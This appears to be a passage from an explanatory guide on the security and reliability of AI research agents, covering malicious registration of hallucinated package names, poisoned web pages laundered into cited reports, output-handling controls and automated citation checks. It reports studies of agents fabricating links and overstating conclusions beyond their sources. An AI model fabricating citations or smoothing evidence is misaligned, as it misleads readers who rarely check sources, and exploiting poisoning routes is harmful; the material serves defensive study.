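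Of 2,282 package names that the models invented, 25 (about 1%) had been registered within roughly six months, at least one of them with malware. If the registered names appear in answers as often as the other invented names, about one package mention in 2,500 would lead to a registered one. An attacker would raise that rate by registering names that models invent often. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed. Churilov did not test agents that can search a registry before choosing a package, and these may invent fewer names.

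Checking that a package exists is not enough to catch invented names. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the package names invented by small models running on users' own computers were already on PyPI, either as low-quality packages occupying the name or as lookalikes of real packages.

A package allowlist is stricter, because the installer fetches only packages that someone has approved. It blocks an invented name whether or not an attacker has registered it, unless a reviewer approves a lookalike by mistake. However, it causes a delay whenever a project needs a new package. An allowlist can also fix each package's version and hash, so that a later malicious release isn't installed automatically. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names earlier, during decoding, to stop the model from inventing them. This avoids failed installations, but a real package can still be malicious.

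### Why rewording doesn't defeat these controls

Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth in OWASP's 2026 list, the largest drop of any entry, even though OWASP widened the category to include terminal escape codes and automatically loaded images. Invicti attributes the fall to the other risks becoming more urgent. The controls are still worth using because they take little effort and, except for code review and scanning, are among the most reliable safeguards an agent can have.

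Escaping and parameterised queries are reliable because they don't depend on judging what a text means or what its author intended. An attacker can reword an injected instruction until a classifier passes it, but correct escaping converts every `<` regardless of the surrounding text, and a database treats a query parameter as data whatever it contains. Microsoft (2025) calls such defences deterministic and prefers them where possible because they offer "hard guarantees", while classifiers and carefully written prompts only make an attack less likely to succeed.

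A guarantee covers only the route that the developer has closed. In the same article, Microsoft said that it also blocks variants of each reported leak, but SearchLeak appeared 11 months later. Both Copilot leaks got past rules that worked as written but did not cover a link format, a moment during display or what a trusted domain would do with an address. Lists of forbidden forms tend to have such gaps, so it is safer to permit a few known forms and remove everything else.

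Even perfect output handling would let through the false notice about Thursday's supplier review, because the notice contains no script, link or control character and would fit any schema with a text field.

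## Checking whether an answer is true and supported

An answer that is safe to display can still be false, a risk that the incident record suggests practitioners underrate. Research agents attach citations to their claims, which seems to make checking easy, but a cited answer can fail in four ways:

- The agent invented the reference, so there is no source to read.
- The source exists but does not support the claim.
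- The source supports the claim but is false.
- Every claim is true and has a sound source, but the answer leaves out facts that would change the conclusion.

### A citation check step by step

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, automated most of a citation check. A parser splits a report into sentences and pairs each one with its citation. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser assigns it to the uncited sentences before it as well. A program then fetches each cited page, and a language model judges whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

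A fetch can fail even though the page exists, because many publishers' sites refuse requests from programs. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried such pages in an automated browser and found that 99.7% were live. If the check can't fetch a claim's source, it should therefore record the claim as unchecked, not false. The judge also needs a verdict between yes and no. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) label each sentence supported, inconclusive or contradictory, and a sentence fails if any part of it is faulty.

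*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step. If a cited passage doesn't support a claim, a program ranks the agent's other passages by the words they share with the claim. It moves the citation to the best match only if the judge finds that this passage supports the claim. Otherwise, it flags the claim and leaves it in the text. An agent that publishes without human review would need a stricter rule, such as removing the claim or stating that it is unconfirmed.

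The judge gives each citation a score for how likely the passage is to support the claim. Goo and colleagues set the threshold for flagging with examples that people have labelled. They sort the scores of n unsupported citations from lowest to highest and choose α, the share of unsupported citations they are willing to miss. The threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, this is the 90th-lowest score. Flagging every citation at or below it catches a new unsupported citation with a probability of at least 90%, however poor the judge is, although a poor judge would also flag many good citations. The guarantee assumes that new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones. If they are subtler, the developer has to label examples from the new field and set the threshold again.

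Checking every claim can be expensive. Huang and colleagues' checker cost $1.16 per claim, and a report may contain hundreds. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by verifying only claims that could change its assessment of a report.

### A paragraph with three claims

Suppose a briefing on the technology sector contains a short paragraph with three cited claims. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes the first two, which are errors from real reports. The third is the false statement about accounting software from the earlier poisoned-memory example.

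| Claim | What the program finds | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UK competition authority closed its investigation into Amazon's marketplace in February 2024. | The government page exists, but gives 3 November as the closing date. | Contradicted | The program corrects the date. |
| Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys was worth $35 billion. | The link doesn't work, and a web archive has no record of it. | Inconclusive | The program finds another source that supports the claim and replaces the link. |
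| The accounting program's security updates end in March. | The page exists and contains this statement. | Supported | The claim stays. |

Deleting every claim with an invented reference would have removed a true statement about Synopsys. The false claim about security updates passes a check against its source because the report repeats that source accurately.

A claim from a planted page gains credibility from the report it appears in, which may contain dozens of correct citations. Luo and colleagues call this citation laundering. If someone publishes the report, other agents may retrieve it as a further source for the claim.

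A checker has to look beyond the cited page to catch a poisoned source. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model picks out a document's central figures, searches for evidence for and against them, and checks whether the cited institution publishes such work. The procedure accepts the document if at least one credible source elsewhere supports the central claim. This would expose many lone planted pages, but a second planted page might satisfy the rule, and a genuine finding reported by only one source could fail it.

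Huang and colleagues' checker also searches the wider literature. Using GPT-4.1, an old model, it judged 83.4% of claims correctly, compared with at most 58.5% for four earlier fact-checkers that rely mostly on search snippets. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowered the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%. The test included deliberately altered claims but no planted web pages, so it doesn't measure resistance to poisoning.

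### How often citations fail

Rao and colleagues count a link as invented if it doesn't work and the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, has no record of it. By this measure, ten commercial models and research agents invented between 3% and 13% of their links. Some of these links may once have led to real pages that the archive missed.

The two deep research agents in the test together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent accounts for the higher rate. It invented 13.3% of its links and supplied nearly three quarters of the pair's total, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may be limited to citing pages it has visited, but they could not confirm this.

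Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links so that the models could replace bad ones before finishing an answer. The share of links confirmed dead fell below 1% for all three, and from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or blocked requests. The results also depended on how well the model used the tool, since the small GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. These models are old now, but the method is simple enough to remain useful.

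Models that cite from memory do much worse. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models without web search, 35.3% of responses from the five models released in 2026 were fabrications, and only 31.8% were correct in every bibliographic field.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences from generative search engines. More recently, Onweller and colleagues tested 11 frontier models. For every model, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of cited pages were on topic, but the share of cited claims that passed the fact check ranged from only 39% to 77%. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) used a model to judge 4,649 biomedical citations that led to real papers. The model rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. It read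 only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full text.

More searching can make citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. They suspect the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. Some failures may also come from the parser, which treats each citation as support for every uncited sentence before it.

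These percentages don't show whether citations have improved since 2023, because the studies used different questions and judges. Goo and colleagues had five automated judges score the same answers, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. Most of the difference came from strict judges rejecting good citations. On a test set with human labels, the strictest judge accepted only 25% of the claims that the sources supported.

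### Conclusions stronger than their evidence

A conclusion can be broader or more definite than the cited documents as a whole justify, even if every citation supports its sentence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. To measure it, they have one agent collect evidence for each conclusion from all the cited documents, while another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A language model then compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

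On one set of research questions, the judge gave 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions a score of 3 or more, which means they were materially misleading. The share was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These shares are uncertain because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags.

One cause seems to be that agents rarely open the pages they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, both relied on search results. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions worked nearly as well alone.

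The method examines only documents that the report cites, so it can't find an important fact if the agent left out both the fact and its source. It would probably also pass a recommendation based on a measure that an attacker invented, as in agenda seeding, if nothing in the cited documents cast doubt on that measure.

A model can often recognise its own overstatements when it checks them separately. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked current OpenAI and Anthropic models whether earlier work had already answered 40 new research questions. The models described a paper as a near match 43 times and were wrong 34 times. When asked to check each paper separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 matches.

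### Checks that need no source

A developer can ask the same question several times in fresh sessions and compare the answers. If the model is guessing a date or an author's name, its guesses will often differ. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method by Manakul and colleagues, looks for this inconsistency. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Different models sometimes invent the same package name, and sessions that read the same poisoned page may repeat the same false claim.

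The model can also state how confident it is. Its confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely are true. The wording of an ordinary answer can be a poor guide to that confidence. When asked separately, the model put the chance that earlier work had answered the question at 10% or less in 210 of Zyskind's cases. In 127 of those, its ordinary answer still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question.

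GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the 40 new questions to be open, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Zyskind raised this to 95% by building the answer from the model's separate judgement and its checks of the cited papers.

An agent with a reliable probability p can abstain when p is too low. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, and abstaining does neither, the agent should answer only when

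p > c / (1 + c).

For c = 4, the threshold is 80%. A test of abstention should report how many questions the model answered as well as how many errors it made. In the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of fabricated responses, but it answered only about half the prompts.

Figures are easier to check. If a report says that revenue rose by 25%, from €80 million to €96 million, a program can calculate that the increase was 20%. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a research agent that has to link its numerical claims to evidence such as a line in the experiment log. A program checks whether each claimed number matches the one in the evidence within a tolerance, allowing for differences in units, and drops claims that have no source. A developer can also rerun the code behind a result. These checks catch copying and calculation errors, but not false data.

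The table shows which failures each check can catch.

| Check | Invented reference | Unsupported claim | False source | Misleading selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing links | Most | No | No | No |
| Comparing each claim with its source | Most | Many | No | No |
| Searching for other sources | Most | Many | Some | Few |
| Comparing conclusions with all cited documents | No | Many | Only if another cited document disagrees | Some |
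| Repeating the question | Some | Some | No | No |
| Confidence and abstention | Some | Some | Few | Few |
| Recalculating figures or rerunning code | No | Wrong figures | No | No |

### Human review

Automatic checks often miss false sources and misleading selections, so it is left to readers to catch them. But readers rarely open citations. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults in 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to results pages with an AI-written summary.

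Many of those searches were probably casual, but people who are asked to check answers don't do much better. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used references most on ChatGPT, but the click rate even there was only about 12%. They still rated their satisfaction with most systems above 4 out of 5. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references.

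Spending more time on an answer may not help readers check it either. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a large experiment in which participants spent more time on their first answer when it had references, but it found no evidence that they noticed invalid ones.

Huang and colleagues found that experts miss errors too. They asked PhD-level experts to check reports in their own fields and hid test claims with known answers in the reports. The experts judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Most of the test claims contained deliberate errors, so an expert who rejected every one would have scored about 84%.

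The experts did much better when they reviewed an agent's verdict and evidence, reaching 90.9% accuracy after three rounds with increasingly capable agents. But when an expert had been right and the agent was wrong, the expert switched to the wrong answer about one time in six. When both had been wrong, the review never corrected the mistake.

The way a program displays evidence also affects how well people check it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) put documents beside the claims instead of linking to outside pages, and about two thirds of participants opened every document. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers faster with short passages from the source than with the full document, and about as well. Explanations written by a language model also saved time, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate. Participants in *Show me the evidence* judged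 answers well with or without explanations, so explanations may do harm mainly when they replace the evidence.

Showing uncertainty can backfire. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking individual words as uncertain made participants agree with the AI more often. Marking uncertain relationships within the answer led participants to open fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they relied on the markings instead of checking for themselves.

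*Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a display that colours supporting and contradicting evidence differently. Readers can also open the works each source cites. This could help against citation laundering, because readers can see whether a page has its own evidence or only repeats another page.

A reader with little time can check only a few citations. If 10 of a report's 50 citations are bad, checking five at random will find at least one bad citation 69% of the time. If only one is bad, as might happen in a targeted attack, the chance of finding it is 10%. Checking the citations for claims that a decision depends on is therefore better than choosing at random.

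For those claims, the reader should also look for a source with direct knowledge. Someone about to replace the accounting program could look for an announcement on its maker's website. Someone who has read that Thursday's supplier review has been cancelled could ask the colleague whose name is on the email.
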